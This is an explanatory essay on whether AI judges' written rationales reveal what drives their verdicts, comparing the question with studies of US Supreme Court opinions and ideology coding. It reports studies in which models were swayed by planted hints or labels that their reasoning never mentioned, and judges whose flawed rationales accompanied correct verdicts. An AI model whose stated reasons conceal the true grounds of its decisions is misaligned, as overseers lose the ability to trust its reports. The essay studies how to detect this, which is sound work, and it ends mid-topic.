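# Do AI judges' written rationales reveal what drives their verdicts?

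## What is an AI judge's rationale, and what would it mean for it to drive the verdict?

An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares answers, usually ones written by other language models. Developers use AI judges where no program can check the answer, such as which of two short stories is better, and where paying people to read everything would cost too much. Most AI judges return a verdict, such as "answer A is better", and a rationale, a passage giving reasons for the verdict. People tend to assume that these reasons are what led to the verdict. Legal scholars have tested the same assumption about courts' published opinions for decades, and researchers have more recently begun to test it on AI judges.

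The assumption is vague. A rationale might report what moved the verdict, help produce it, or simply make a good case for it, and it can do one of these without the others. To see how, it helps to know what happens from when a judge receives two answers to when its verdict is used.

### How an AI judge works

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prints a typical judge prompt in full. The prompt contains a client's question and two chatbots' responses, and instructs the model to act as an impartial judge, briefly summarize its reasoning, and then choose A or B. The model generates its reply one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. The same process produces the rationale and the verdict as one string of text, with no separate components for choosing and explaining.

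An older design, the scalar reward model, returns only a number. *RRC* (2026) sets out the usual construction: a language model reads the request and one answer, and a final linear layer turns its last internal representation into a single score. To compare two answers one scores each and takes the higher. Developers fit such a model to pairs that people have already ranked, using the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their scores:

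P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here x is the request, r is the score, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Scalar models take little compute to run and are often accurate on familiar kinds of data. But *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that they give no explicit account of why one response won. A generative reward model is an AI judge that writes text before or alongside its preference, and whose preferences are used to train another model. It is appealing partly because the text seems to explain why one response won.

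The training itself runs in a loop. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used it to train models to write stories. The model in training, known as the policy, writes two stories for the same prompt. The judge compares them twice, once in each order, since a judge may favor an answer for its position. The training program adds up the two verdicts and drops the pair if they cancel. The surviving pairs go into direct preference optimization, a method that makes the winning story more probable and the losing one less so, relative to a frozen reference model. For a winner w and a loser l it minimizes

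−log σ( β [ log π(w|x)/π₀(w|x) − log π(l|x)/π₀(l|x) ] )

where π is the probability that the policy gives to a story, π₀ is the probability under the reference model, and β sets how tightly training ties the one to the other. The updated policy then writes fresh stories and the loop starts again.

That formula does not include the rationale, so the policy receives only the judge's choice of winning story. If a judge favors some kind of story for a reason that its rationales never mention, the policy can still pick up that preference, and someone who reads only the rationales will not anticipate it. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes a variant in which the judge writes an explanation and the reward is the log-probability it then gives to the verdict token "A", so the explanation affects the reward only by changing that probability.

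### The trace, the rationale and the verdict

Many recent models also produce a thinking trace, a longer working text that comes before the rationale and the verdict and that users often never see. The rationale is not necessarily a summary of this trace. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 openly available reasoning models exam questions with misleading hints and examined the 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer that the hint pointed to. In 55.4% of them, the trace contained words connected with the hint and the visible answer contained none. The reverse happened in 0.5%. These figures come from keyword matching that counted ordinary words such as "source" and "pattern", which are much more likely to appear in a trace of several thousand tokens than in a short answer. The models were also answering exam questions, not judging. Still, the first figure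 varied so much between models (from 19.6% to 94.7%) that one cannot assume a visible explanation includes what the trace contained.

A language model writes from left to right, so a passage can influence only what comes after it. A rationale written after the verdict cannot have caused it, even if the rationale is accurate. Some experiments appear to use judges that give the verdict first. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six models for an output with two fields, listed as the selected response and the reason. If the models filled in the fields in that order, their reasons could not have affected their verdicts. The same is true of any explanation that a user asks for after the verdict.

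A rationale written before the verdict can affect it, but doesn't necessarily do so. The judge may have already decided in its thinking trace, or without writing any text. Young cites research on models' internal activity which found that models often settle on an answer early and then keep producing reasoning. The rationale may also announce the winner in its first sentence, in which case the rest only comments on a decision already made.

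*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) ran into this last problem when it tried to use the probabilities at the token where the verdict begins to measure how close certain judges had come to returning a verdict of "conflicting". The measurement failed because the judges had to fill in a reasoning field first. They had already committed to a verdict there, so the verdict token only repeated it. This is also a problem for the reward in *Reward Auditor*, since a log-probability taken after an explanation may largely measure how clearly the explanation has already named the winner.

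### Disclosure, causal role and soundness

Disclosure means that a rationale names the factors that influenced the verdict. Causal role means that the rationale's text affects the verdict, so different text would have led to a different verdict. Soundness means that the rationale's claims are true and support the verdict, whatever produced the verdict. A reader can check soundness from the request and the two answers alone, but needs an experiment to check disclosure and causal role because they concern how the verdict came about.

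An invented example shows how one of these properties can be present without another. A parent asks for an explanation of why the sky is blue that a ten-year-old would understand. Answer A is that air bounces blue light around more than the other colors, so blue reaches us from all over the sky. Answer B gives the same explanation in terms of wavelengths and adds a sentence on why sunsets are red. Both are correct. B is labeled "written by a physics teacher", and the judge picks B. An experimenter then moves the label to A without changing the text of either answer, and the judge picks A.

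The label is a cue, a feature that should not affect the verdict. The two versions are a matched pair because the experimenter changed only the label, so the switch from B to A shows that the label affected the verdict. The table gives four rationales the judge might have written for choosing B. Where the rationale comes before the verdict, suppose the experimenter also reran the judge with an even-handed paragraph in place of the rationale, and the verdict changed to A.

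| Rationale for choosing B | Written | Disclosure | Causal role | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "B comes from a physics teacher, and A has the science backwards." | After the verdict | Yes | No | No |
| "B also explains red sunsets, which a curious child will ask about next." | After the verdict | No | No | Yes |
| "A has the science backwards, and B gets it right." | Before the verdict | No | Yes | No |
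| "B also explains red sunsets, which a curious child will ask about next." | Before the verdict | No | Yes | Yes |

The rationale that mentions the physics teacher identifies the real influence on the verdict, but it comes too late to have had any effect, and its claim about A is false. When the judge writes that false claim first, without mentioning the teacher, the claim determines the verdict, but that is its only merit. The sentence about sunsets appears in two cases. In one, the judge writes it after the verdict, as a post hoc rationalization, which means giving acceptable reasons for a decision already reached on other grounds. In the other, the judge writes the same sentence before the verdict, and it produces the verdict. A reader cannot tell which case it is by rereading the sentence.

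When the judge writes the sunset sentence first, the label on B makes it more likely to write something in B's favor, which in turn makes it more likely to choose B. The label influences the verdict through the rationale, but the rationale never mentions the label. An overseer can confirm that the rationale affects the verdict and that its facts are correct, but neither check will reveal that the label decided the verdict.

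Something close to this happens in real models. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, gave models multiple-choice questions with an added line saying that a Stanford professor favored an answer that was wrong, or at least different from the model's original one. They kept the cases in which the model switched to the professor's answer and its written reasoning did not mention the professor. Then they removed the professor from the question, put the reasoning from the hinted run back in, and measured the probability of the professor's answer. It was higher than with the model's original reasoning in all three of the small models they tested first, on all three sets of questions, so the reasoning had carried the hint's influence.

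Some of the hint's influence on the answer did not pass through the written reasoning. The models' answers shifted when the professor was removed but the hinted reasoning was kept, and also when the professor was present but the original reasoning was kept. The relative size of the two shifts varied by model and question set. When the hint was a metadata tag that gave the answer away, the direct effect was generally larger than the effect through the reasoning. The model that Zaman and Srivastava used to detect mentions of the hint performed poorly, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%, so some of the reasoning counted as silent may have mentioned the professor. The study also used exam questions. A judge comparing two essays has more room to slant its account than a model choosing among four options, which is a reason to expect the effect in judges but does not demonstrate it.

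Researchers often use "faithful" to cover both disclosure and causal role when they assess a model's reasoning. A common test calls reasoning unfaithful if a hint changed the answer and the reasoning doesn't mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava object that such reasoning may only be incomplete, since it can still help produce the answer. Separating the two properties reduces the disagreement, because the reasoning in their experiment has a causal role but lacks disclosure. A rationale can also mention a cue that made no difference, and a test that only counts mentions would wrongly score it as honest.

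*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tests whether a judge is cue-invariant, meaning that its ranking and explanation both stay the same when an experimenter changes the labels but not the texts. The paper measures the two separately because a label can affect the explanation without changing the verdict. If neither changes, there is little reason to worry about those labels. If both change, the label may have slanted the judge's reasons, which then led to the verdict, or it may have driven the verdict directly, with the reasons added to justify it. To tell these possibilities apart, an experimenter has to change the rationale as well as the label.

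### Why correct verdicts leave the reasons free

One might hope that training would bring reasons and verdicts into line, on the thought that a judge which is right often enough must be looking at the right things. The arithmetic gives no such assurance. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, write the judge's output as a pair, a rationale r and a verdict v. Training on verdicts alone gives a reward of 1 when v matches the correct verdict v* and 0 otherwise, so that the judge's expected reward on a given comparison is

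Σ P(r, v*) = P(v*)

where the sum runs over every rationale the judge might write. The rationale drops out. Two judges that reach the correct verdict 80% of the time earn the same reward, even if one checks each claim in the answers and the other writes "B is more detailed" every time. When the rationale comes first, training does discourage text that leads to wrong verdicts, but among all the texts that lead to the right one it has no preference.

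*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini. A user asked for short advertisements for a product called "Tips", with a limit of 100. Human experts preferred response B and gave four reasons, among them that A left out the product's name and ran over the limit. Both models also chose B. o3's reasons matched three of the experts' four, but o3-mini's matched none. o3-mini praised B's emoji and credited B with respecting the limit because its heading contained the words "Under 100 Characters", without checking the length of either response. Over the whole benchmark, the two models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's agreement with the human reasons was almost 50% lower.

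A judge can reach the correct verdict through flawed reasoning largely because there are so few possible verdicts. A model that reasons badly about a hard mathematics problem will rarely get the right number, but a judge with two options can guess and be right half the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues compared mathematics with pairwise judging and found almost no correct mathematical answers based on invalid reasoning. In pairwise judging, flawed critiques accompanied the correct verdict at a rate of 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% for a small specialized judge. The researchers counted a critique as flawed when it did not resemble the human one, even if it gave a good reason the human had missed. The true rates may therefore be lower, but the difference between mathematics and judging is too large for this to explain the whole gap.

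Reinforcement learning can make rationales worse. In the standard method that Wang, Wang and colleagues describe, every token in a judgment receives the same credit, based on the verdict, so a lucky guess reinforces the bad reasons that came before it. When Wang, Liu and colleagues trained a judge on verdicts alone, its agreement with human reasons fell from 25% to 21%, and the share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. They suspect that the model often picks the winner first and then praises it, even though it writes the reasons before the verdict. They may well be right, but a judge that praised one response without comparing the two, and then based its verdict on that praise, would produce the same pattern.

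Several groups now train AI judges on their rationales as well as their verdicts. They reward rationales that agree with human reasons or support the verdict, which is close to rewarding soundness. Sun and colleagues also score coverage, meaning whether a rationale addresses the issues that matter to the comparison. The sunset sentence would lose marks for coverage because it ignores that a ten-year-old may not understand talk of wavelengths. They acknowledge that good scores do not show that a rationale reflects how the judge actually decided.

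### Courts as a comparison

Like a court, an AI judge issues a decision and gives reasons for it. Human judges have strong incentives to make their reasons look principled, because a higher court may reverse a ruling that rests on an improper ground, lawyers and colleagues will scrutinize the opinion, and later courts may have to follow it. A judge who ruled against a defendant out of dislike would be unlikely to say so in the opinion. Judges may also write much of an opinion after reaching the decision. Justices of the US Supreme Court vote in private soon after they hear a case, and one of the majority then writes the opinion, although a justice occasionally switches sides over a draft. An AI judge has no reputation to protect, but it learned to write from text in which people justify themselves, and its developers then trained it toward replies that people approve of, so we should expect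 it to give acceptable-sounding reasons too.

An investigator can test an AI judge in ways that are impossible with a human judge. Anyone with access to a model can rerun the same case as often as they like, with one fact changed and no memory of the first hearing, and can also edit the model's text partway through. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century and planted a sentence in the thinking trace, for instance that the model must leave Einstein out because it hates humans. The expected name appeared in over 99% of lists without the edit and in 8% to 26% with it, depending on the model. When the experimenters then asked why the name was missing, the models gave the planted reason in only 1% to 18% of replies, or 14% to 71% when the planted reason was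 milder.

With an open model, an investigator can also examine its internal activity. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) describes experiments that read preferences from judges' internal activity and alter that activity while the judge is running to see whether the verdict changes. The paper treats whether altering a signal changes the verdict as a separate question from whether the judge relied on that signal to reach its original verdict, since an alteration could change the verdict even if the judge had not relied on that signal.

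## What does scoring judges' ideology show about their opinions, and can AI judges be scored the same way?

Nobody can rerun a US Supreme Court case with one fact changed, so political scientists have mostly looked for patterns in the justices' votes. In a method called ideology coding, they score each justice's political leaning, classify each vote as liberal or conservative, and test how well the scores predict the votes. Opinions almost never cite the author's politics, so if politics predicts the votes well, the opinions probably leave something out. An overseer can similarly test whether features such as an answer's length predict an AI judge's verdicts.

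### Four accounts of how judges decide

Judges themselves suspected that written opinions justify decisions already reached by other means, before anyone had statistics on the question. In 1929 Joseph Hutcheson, a federal trial judge in Texas, wrote that he decided hard cases by studying the material, brooding over it and waiting for a hunch about the right result. The logical argument, he wrote, appeared only in the opinion. In *Law and the Modern Mind* (1930), Jerome Frank, a lawyer who later became a federal judge, argued that judges, like other people, usually start from a conclusion and then look for premises to support it. Both men were describing post hoc rationalization, though Hutcheson thought that a trained judge's hunch was a good way to decide.

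Hutcheson and Frank were legal realists, members of a loose movement that doubted whether rules decide cases. Its leading academic, Karl Llewellyn, gave a larger role to precedent, meaning earlier rulings on the same question. *The Behavior of Federal Judges* (Epstein, Landes and Posner, 2013) quotes him attributing the force of precedent to habit, laziness about reworking solved problems, and a common feeling that similar cases should be treated alike. On this view, a judge may really follow an earlier case, but partly from motives that no opinion mentions.

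Political scientists later turned these ideas into testable models. Under the legal model, the Court decides a case by applying precedent, the plain meaning of the Constitution and statutes, and the intentions of their drafters to the facts. If that is right, an opinion that cites those things is a fair account of the decision. Segal and Spaeth (2002), in *The Supreme Court and the Attitudinal Model Revisited*, reject the legal model because lawyers on both sides of a Supreme Court case can usually find supporting precedents and a plausible reading of the text, which makes the model compatible with any result. In their own attitudinal model, justices vote according to their ideological attitudes instead. In their best-known example, William Rehnquist voted as he did because he was extremely conservative, and Thurgood Marshall because he was extremely liberal.

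They apply the model in full only to the justices' votes on who wins. Supreme Court justices have life tenure, rarely want a higher office, answer to no higher court and choose which cases to hear, so little stops them from voting as they like. Law professors mostly still accept some version of the legal model. *Attitudes About Attitudes*, a review of the book in the *Michigan Law Review*, reports that law professors believe the law constrains the Court, whereas most political scientists do not.

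In *The Choices Justices Make* (1998), Lee Epstein and Jack Knight agree that justices mostly want to shape policy, but argue that they act strategically because a justice normally needs four colleagues for a majority and may also have to consider how Congress will respond. A justice may therefore sign an opinion they would not have written alone. Some of the reasons in it are then compromises, and a reader of the opinion can't tell which ones.

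### How researchers score a justice

The obvious way to learn a justice's politics is to look at the justice's votes, but a researcher who then uses those politics to explain the votes has gone in a circle. Segal and Cover (1989), in *Ideological Values and the Votes of U.S. Supreme Court Justices*, avoided this by using newspaper editorials. Newspapers comment on a nominee between the president's nomination and the Senate's confirmation, so before the nominee has cast a single vote on the Court. Segal (2017), in *All Relationships Dissipate Except This*, names the four papers they used: the *New York Times* and *Washington Post*, which leaned left, and the *Los Angeles Times* and *Chicago Tribune*, which leaned right. Coders marked each paragraph according to whether it portrayed the nominee as liberal, moderate or conservative, and ignored paragraphs that had no bearing on ideology. The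 nominee's score is

(liberal paragraphs − conservative paragraphs) / (liberal + moderate + conservative paragraphs)

which runs from −1 for the most conservative to +1 for the most liberal.

The votes come from a database built by Harold Spaeth, which labels each vote liberal or conservative. A vote to uphold a criminal conviction, for example, counts as conservative. The researcher then calculates the liberal share of each justice's votes and correlates it with the justice's score. Segal and Spaeth (2003) published these figures for 21 justices in a reply to their critics, which appeared in *Law and Courts*, a newsletter for political scientists who study courts. The table shows eight of those justices.

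| Justice | Score from editorials | Liberal votes in civil liberties cases | Liberal votes in all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall | 1.00 | 81.4% | 74.0% |
| Harlan | 0.75 | 43.6% | 46.5% |
| Warren | 0.50 | 78.6% | 76.7% |
| O'Connor | −0.17 | 35.5% | 39.7% |
| Stevens | −0.50 | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| Burger | −0.77 | 29.6% | 35.6% |
| Blackmun | −0.77 | 52.8% | 54.3% |
| Rehnquist | −0.91 | 19.8% | 30.7% |

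The editorial writers were right about Marshall and Rehnquist. But they saw no difference between Warren Burger and Harry Blackmun, who went on to vote very differently, and they thought John Harlan was much more liberal than he proved to be.

A correlation of 1 would mean that the liberal share rises in a perfect straight line with the score, and a correlation of 0 would mean no such trend. Segal and Cover found a correlation of 0.80 in civil liberties cases for the 18 justices from Earl Warren to Anthony Kennedy. Segal reports that when researchers extended the data, the correlation was 0.69 going back to 1946, 0.76 for the years 1953 to 1999, and 0.94 for justices of the Roberts Court, which began in 2005. He contrasts these figures with a typical correlation of about 0.3 between people's attitudes and their behavior. This comparison makes the scores look somewhat better than they should,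 because each justice's liberal share is an average over many votes, and averaging removes much of what was peculiar to each case. The 0.94 is also based on only eight justices.

In the same newsletter, Howard Gillman objected that the 0.76 came only from civil liberties cases, where one would expect ideology to matter most. Segal and Spaeth reran the analysis on almost all of the 5,837 cases since 1953 and got a correlation of 0.757, against 0.758 before, which they treated as a decisive answer. But the slope of the line fell. A justice whose score was one point higher cast 23.5 percentage points more liberal votes in civil liberties cases, but only 18.0 points more across all cases. The scores predicted the justices' order about equally well in both sets, but the justices' voting records were closer together in the larger one. In the table, Marshall and Rehnquist are 62 points apart on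 civil liberties and 43 points apart overall. So Gillman had a point about how much ideology matters outside the most divisive cases.

Editorials give a justice one score for life, and some justices change. The scores that Martin and Quinn publish, for every term from October 1937 to October 2024, follow such changes by using the votes themselves. Their model gives justice j a position θ in term t and sets the chance that the justice votes to reverse the lower court in case k at

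P(reverse) = Φ(aₖ + bₖθⱼₜ)

Here Φ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, aₖ is how strongly the case pulls every justice toward reversal, and bₖ is how sharply it divides them along the scale. A justice's position can move a little from one term to the next. The program uses only the votes and searches for the positions that make those votes most likely, so justices who usually vote together end up close together.

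Clarence Thomas's Martin–Quinn score summarizes how he votes, so it would be circular to say that he votes conservatively because his score is conservative. The score also reflects any consistent difference among the justices, whether in their politics or in how they read statutes. It still describes well which justices vote together. It is also useful to a researcher who wants to show that something other ideology matters, because using a score built from the votes credits ideology with as much of the voting as it could possibly explain.

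### Do justices follow precedents they opposed?

These correlations are only indirect evidence about opinions. Justices constantly write in their opinions that an earlier ruling settles the matter, and Spaeth and Segal (1999) tested that reason more directly in *Majority Rule or Minority Will*. They assume that precedent influences a justice only if it leads to a result that the justice would not otherwise have reached. Take *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that recognized a constitutional right to abortion. A justice who agreed with *Roe* and later cited it would have reached the same result without it, so that justice's votes can't show whether precedent had any influence. But if justices who dissented in *Roe* began to uphold abortion rights in later cases, precedent had probably influenced them.

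Justices who had dissented from a ruling seldom followed it as precedent in later cases. According to SCOTUSblog, an earlier version of the test, from 1996, covered 15 justices who had dissented from landmark rulings, and they kept to their original position in about nine votes out of ten. The 1999 book extended the test across the Court's whole history, with much the same result, although precedent had a slight influence in the least prominent cases.

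The design is strong because it looks only at cases where the stated reason and the justice's known preference conflict, but it selects the people most opposed to each ruling. A justice who mildly disagreed, or who joined the Court later and would have dissented, might behave differently. A dissenter who keeps dissenting may also sincerely believe that the original ruling misread the Constitution, which is a legal reason. *The U.S. Supreme Court's Incorporation and Interpretation of Precedent* (Spriggs and Hansford, 2002) examined how the Court treats its precedents rather than how dissenters vote. It found that strongly negative treatment of a precedent depended partly on the precedent's legal relevance and on whether earlier decisions had already treated it negatively, which the attitudinal model does not predict.

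Counting votes to overturn precedents is less informative. Schultz and Bourgault (2025) found that on the Roberts Court, Republican appointees voted to reject constitutional precedents far more often than Democratic appointees did. Schultz and Bourgault infer that the Republican appointees have too little respect for precedent. It could also mean that the precedents up for reconsideration were mostly ones that conservatives disliked.

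### Objections and replies

An association between judges' ideology and their votes doesn't show that ideology caused the votes. Law & Liberty's *How Much Judicial Politicization is There?* offers another explanation. Presidents and senators choose nominees whose legal philosophy tends to produce the results they want. A judge could then apply that philosophy honestly in every case, without considering politics, and still have a conservative record. As law students or young lawyers, judges may also have drifted toward philosophies that suited their values.

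Gillman thinks it matters a great deal whether justices turn sincere convictions into law or announce rules they don't believe in. Segal and Spaeth answer that nobody can test a judge's sincerity, and that a legal model which asks only that judges convince themselves explains nothing. Both sides seem right. The scores cannot separate sincere opinions from cynical ones, but the difference matters to anyone who reads opinions as evidence. A sincere judge states the method that produced the vote and leaves out only why the judge came to hold it or why a president chose a judge who did, while a cynical judge states none of the real reasons for the vote.

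Critics also complain about the coding. Gillman points out that Spaeth already knew how the justices had voted when he assigned directions to their votes, and that he had a career's investment in the result. *Bush v. Gore*, the ruling that ended the Florida recount in the 2000 presidential election, counts as conservative based on who won, but arguably as liberal based on its equal protection argument. By Gillman's account, when scholars at a conference asked Spaeth whether he had a rule for choosing between the litigant and the legal issue, he said he decided case by case. Segal and Spaeth reply that reliability checks on the direction of decisions gave 98.6% for the Warren Court and 99.5% for the Burger Court. Those figures show that the coding is consistent, but not that the scheme is a good one. Braman and Pickerill (2009), in *Path Dependence in Studies of Legal Decision Making*, note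 that scholars were making similar complaints in the 1960s.

Ideology's influence also varies by court. Epstein and colleagues found that it was weakest in the federal trial courts, stronger in the courts of appeals and strongest at the Supreme Court. The Supreme Court picks its cases and tends to pick ones where the legal arguments are evenly balanced, while trial courts must take whatever people file, including many cases with an obvious answer. Even at the Supreme Court, more than 30% of decisions were unanimous. Herbert Kritzer finds it hard to believe that attitudes alone could lead nine such different people to agree so often. Segal and Spaeth think they could, if a case is lopsided enough to fall on the same side of every justice's threshold, and they say they have seen no good evidence for any other explanation.

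The most serious limitation of ideology coding for studying opinions is that it uses only votes. In 1978 the Court ordered a medical school in California to admit Allan Bakke, a white applicant who had challenged its racial quota. Some of the justices who sided with him thought the school could not consider race at all, while another objected only to the way it did so. The database records the same vote for all of them. James Spriggs argues that justices care more about the rule an opinion lays down than about which party wins, and that they bargain mostly over its wording. Segal and Spaeth concede that using only votes loses some information, but cite research finding that the ideological content of opinions closely tracked the votes. Even so, because the method never examines the justices' reasons, it can show at most that those reasons omit something, not that they had no effect.

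### Evidence that the law matters

Mark Richards and Herbert Kritzer proposed in 2002 that precedent works more subtly than the dissenter test assumes. A landmark ruling may not dictate later outcomes, but it can change which facts the justices attend to. They call the framework that such a ruling creates a jurisprudential regime. In free speech cases, they compared votes before and after *Grayned v. Rockford*, a 1972 ruling that changed how courts evaluate restrictions on speech. After the ruling, targeting the content of speech counted more heavily against a restriction in the justices' votes.

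Kritzer then applied the idea to police searches, using *Illinois v. Gates*. In that 1983 ruling, the Supreme Court told courts to consider all the circumstances, rather than fixed requirements, when judging whether police had good grounds for a search. Before the ruling, a lower court's finding that the police had such grounds made no measurable difference to the justices' votes. After it, such a finding made them significantly more likely to uphold the search. The change also appeared among justices who served in both periods, so new appointments can't fully explain it.

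Segal and Spaeth suggest that "attitudinal regimes" would be just as good a name, since an increasingly conservative Court could have produced both the 1983 ruling and the votes that followed. As a sharper test, they propose checking whether the facts that a new rule makes relevant start to affect the votes of a justice who opposed the rule, once the Court has adopted it.

Jeffrey Lax and Kelly Rader raised a statistical problem with the standard test for a regime change in *Legal Constraints on Supreme Court Decision Making* (2010). The test treats every vote as independent evidence, but the nine votes in one case share the same facts and legal questions. They therefore provide much less evidence than nine independent votes would, and chance differences between two periods can look significant. Lax and Rader instead used a randomization test, which measures how often a difference that large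 appears when the data are randomly reshuffled between "before" and "after". They found little evidence that precedents of this kind had affected the justices' votes.

Lindquist and Klein (2006), in *The Influence of Jurisprudential Considerations on Supreme Court Decisionmaking*, allowed for the dependence between votes in the same case and still found an influence that looks legal. The regional federal courts of appeals in the United States, known as circuits, sometimes disagree about what a law means. Lindquist and Klein studied 2,988 individual votes in 338 cases from 1985 to 1995 in which the Supreme Court settled such a disagreement. They treated the circuits on each side as a group. If the justices want a legally sound answer, they should tend to favor the position that more circuits had adopted, that had drawn fewer dissents from circuit judges, and that had the support of more respected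 judges. They measured respect by how often judges on other circuits cited a judge by name.

All three factors helped predict the justices' votes, even when as much as possible was attributed to Martin–Quinn scores. The effects were modest. A justice was about 6 percentage points more likely to support the side seeking reversal when it had a three-circuit advantage than when the circuits were evenly split. The probability rose by 16 points when all three factors moved from their middle values to strongly favorable ones.

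Lindquist and Klein also checked whether ideology could explain these results. Republican presidents had appointed most of the circuit judges, so a shared conservatism might explain why the justices sided with the majority of circuits. The effect should then have been stronger for conservative justices, but if anything it was stronger for liberal ones. The circuits were not simply guessing what the Supreme Court would do either, because those that ruled shortly before the Court were no more likely to be on the winning side. The study does not cover cases without a conflict, and it infers a concern for the law from things like head counts, because the researchers found no good way to measure an argument's quality. Within those limits, it is better evidence than the studies of regimes.

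The result about respected judges has two possible explanations. The justices may give weight to a famous name, or judges may become famous because they write better arguments, which would persuade the justices with or without the name. Lindquist and Klein count both as legal influence. An overseer of an AI judge would want to tell them apart, because a label such as "written by a physics teacher" might produce the same kind of deference as a famous name.

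### Language models on the justices' scale

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, applied ideology coding to language models. They collected 1,749 matters that the Supreme Court decided between 2006 and 2026, with the justices' individual votes for 1,444 of them. They asked each language model to pretend to be a Supreme Court judge and choose a side. They then used the answers of 40 models and the votes of 16 justices to place them all on one line, using a statistical model similar to Martin and Quinn's but with positions that stay fixed over time. Antonin Scalia anchored the conservative end and Ruth Bader Ginsburg the liberal end.

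All 32 models plotted fell to the left of John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy, two moderately conservative justices. Even so, most models agreed with Democratic and Republican appointees at similar rates, largely because so many of the Court's decisions are unanimous or nearly so. The models may also have remembered the outcomes of some famous cases instead of judging them.

Aldahoul and colleagues use "ideology" to mean a pattern in the positions that a model expresses in a given role, and make no claim about beliefs. In their results, a model's position could change with its role. GLM 5 Turbo was one of the most conservative models as a member of Congress, one of the nearest to the center as a justice, and one of the most liberal as an ordinary voter. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, was among the most liberal as a justice. But it was also the only model whose answers were not largely consistent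 when the researchers reordered the options, so its position may partly reflect noise.

The researchers also tested three models on survey questions before and after the training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant, and all three moved to the left. A score therefore describes one version of a model under one kind of prompt. The models gave no reasons for their choices, so the study doesn't show how well a model's rationale would match its votes.

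### A regression profile of an AI judge

When an AI judge compares two explanations of why the sky is blue, politics is unlikely to matter much. The features worth coding are those that should affect the verdict, such as factual errors, and those that might affect it but shouldn't, such as length, formatting or a named source.

Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, used a language model to extract the facts from French appeal rulings on where children should live after their parents separate. He then trained programs to predict the outcomes, some each on a single judge's rulings and one on rulings from many judges. The best single-judge program reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that penalizes both false alarms and misses) of 92.85%, against 82.63% for the general program, which had learned from 20 to 100 times as many rulings. The single-judge programs did not predict other judges'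 rulings well, which suggests that judges have stable habits of their own.

Some of the difference may arise because judges in different regions hear different families. Some may also arise because children went to their mothers in 67% of rulings, so a judge who nearly always ruled that way would be easy to predict. A more basic problem is that the facts came from the rulings themselves. A judge who has decided for the mother may describe the facts in her favor, so a program that predicts the outcome from that description is partly relying on the judge's justification for it. For the same reason, a profile of an AI judge should use features taken from its answers, never from its rationales.

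Suppose an overseer has 5,000 verdicts from one AI judge. A program counts the words in each answer and records any label that names a source. People mark the factual errors without seeing the verdicts, which avoids the problem that Gillman raised about Spaeth's database. The overseer then fits a logistic regression to 4,000 of the comparisons:

P(judge picks A) = σ(b₀ + b₁ΔL + b₂ΔS + b₃ΔE)

ΔL is the length of A minus the length of B, and ΔS and ΔE are the same differences for expert labels and errors. If A always comes first in the prompt, b₀ measures any preference for the first position. Without b₀, this is the Bradley–Terry formula, where each answer's score is a weighted sum of its visible features. The features are independent of the verdicts, as editorials are independent of a justice's votes, but the overseer chose the weights to fit the verdicts. The remaining 1,000 comparisons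 show whether the weights also predict verdicts they weren't fitted to.

Suppose length, measured in hundreds of words, has a weight of 0.7 (an invented figure). If two answers are otherwise equal and position makes no difference, the judge will pick one that is 100 words longer with probability σ(0.7), or about 67%. If the difference is 200 words, the probability is about 80%. The overseer then counts how many rationales mention length. If hardly any do, the rationales probably omit something that affects the verdicts. It is also suspicious if most rationales praise accuracy but errors have almost no weight. The counting takes care, because "thorough" might refer to an answer's length or its content.

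The weight on length may also be misleading, because longer answers tend to cover more of the question, which a good judge should care about. If the overseer adds a measure of coverage, the weight on length might drop from 0.7 to 0.2, which would give the longer answer only a 55% chance of winning. Nobody can be sure of having measured everything relevant. Legal philosophy raises the same difficulty for ideology scores, and it applies to expert labels too, if experts really do write better answers.

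The mix of comparisons affects the result, as the mix of cases does with courts. We might expect length or a label to matter most when two answers are about equally good, so a test set full of easy comparisons could make an AI judge look more principled than it is. An overseer can write as many close comparisons as the study needs, which is an advantage over legal scholars, who must work with the cases the Court chose to hear.

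The logic of the dissenter test also applies to AI judges. Suppose a judge's rationales often give brevity as the reason for preferring an answer. When the shorter answer also has the expert label, the judge might have chosen it for the label, so those comparisons can't show whether brevity matters. The useful comparisons are the ones where the longer answer has the label. If the judge usually picks the longer answer in these and stops mentioning brevity in its rationales, then brevity was probably never a strong reason.

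These methods can reveal a pattern worth testing, and they may show that a judge's rationales, taken together, are a poor guide to its verdicts. They cannot explain why a judge reached a particular verdict. Lindquist and Klein's model gives Marshall a 71% chance of supporting the side that asked for a reversal in a typical case where that side took the liberal position. This implies that he would vote the other way in 29% of such cases, but the model cannot identify which ones.

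The same is true of the AI judge that picks the longer of two otherwise equal answers 67% of the time. Even if length is the cause, the preference accounts for only about 17 of every 67 verdicts for the longer answer, because a judge with no preference for length would still pick the longer answer in about 50 of every 100 comparisons. The regression cannot identify which verdicts those are. To find out whether length decided a particular verdict, the overseer needs a matched pair that differs only in length, much like the pairs experimenters have given to human judges.

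## What do human judges write when an irrelevant fact sways them?

A human judge cannot hear the same case twice afresh, so experimenters use many judges. They write two versions of a case that differ in one fact, give each judge one version at random, and compare the two groups' decisions. Some judges are stricter than others, but random assignment tends to spread the strict ones across both groups. If the groups still differ by more than chance would explain, the changed fact must be responsible. The experimenters can also ask the judges for written reasons and check whether they mention that fact.

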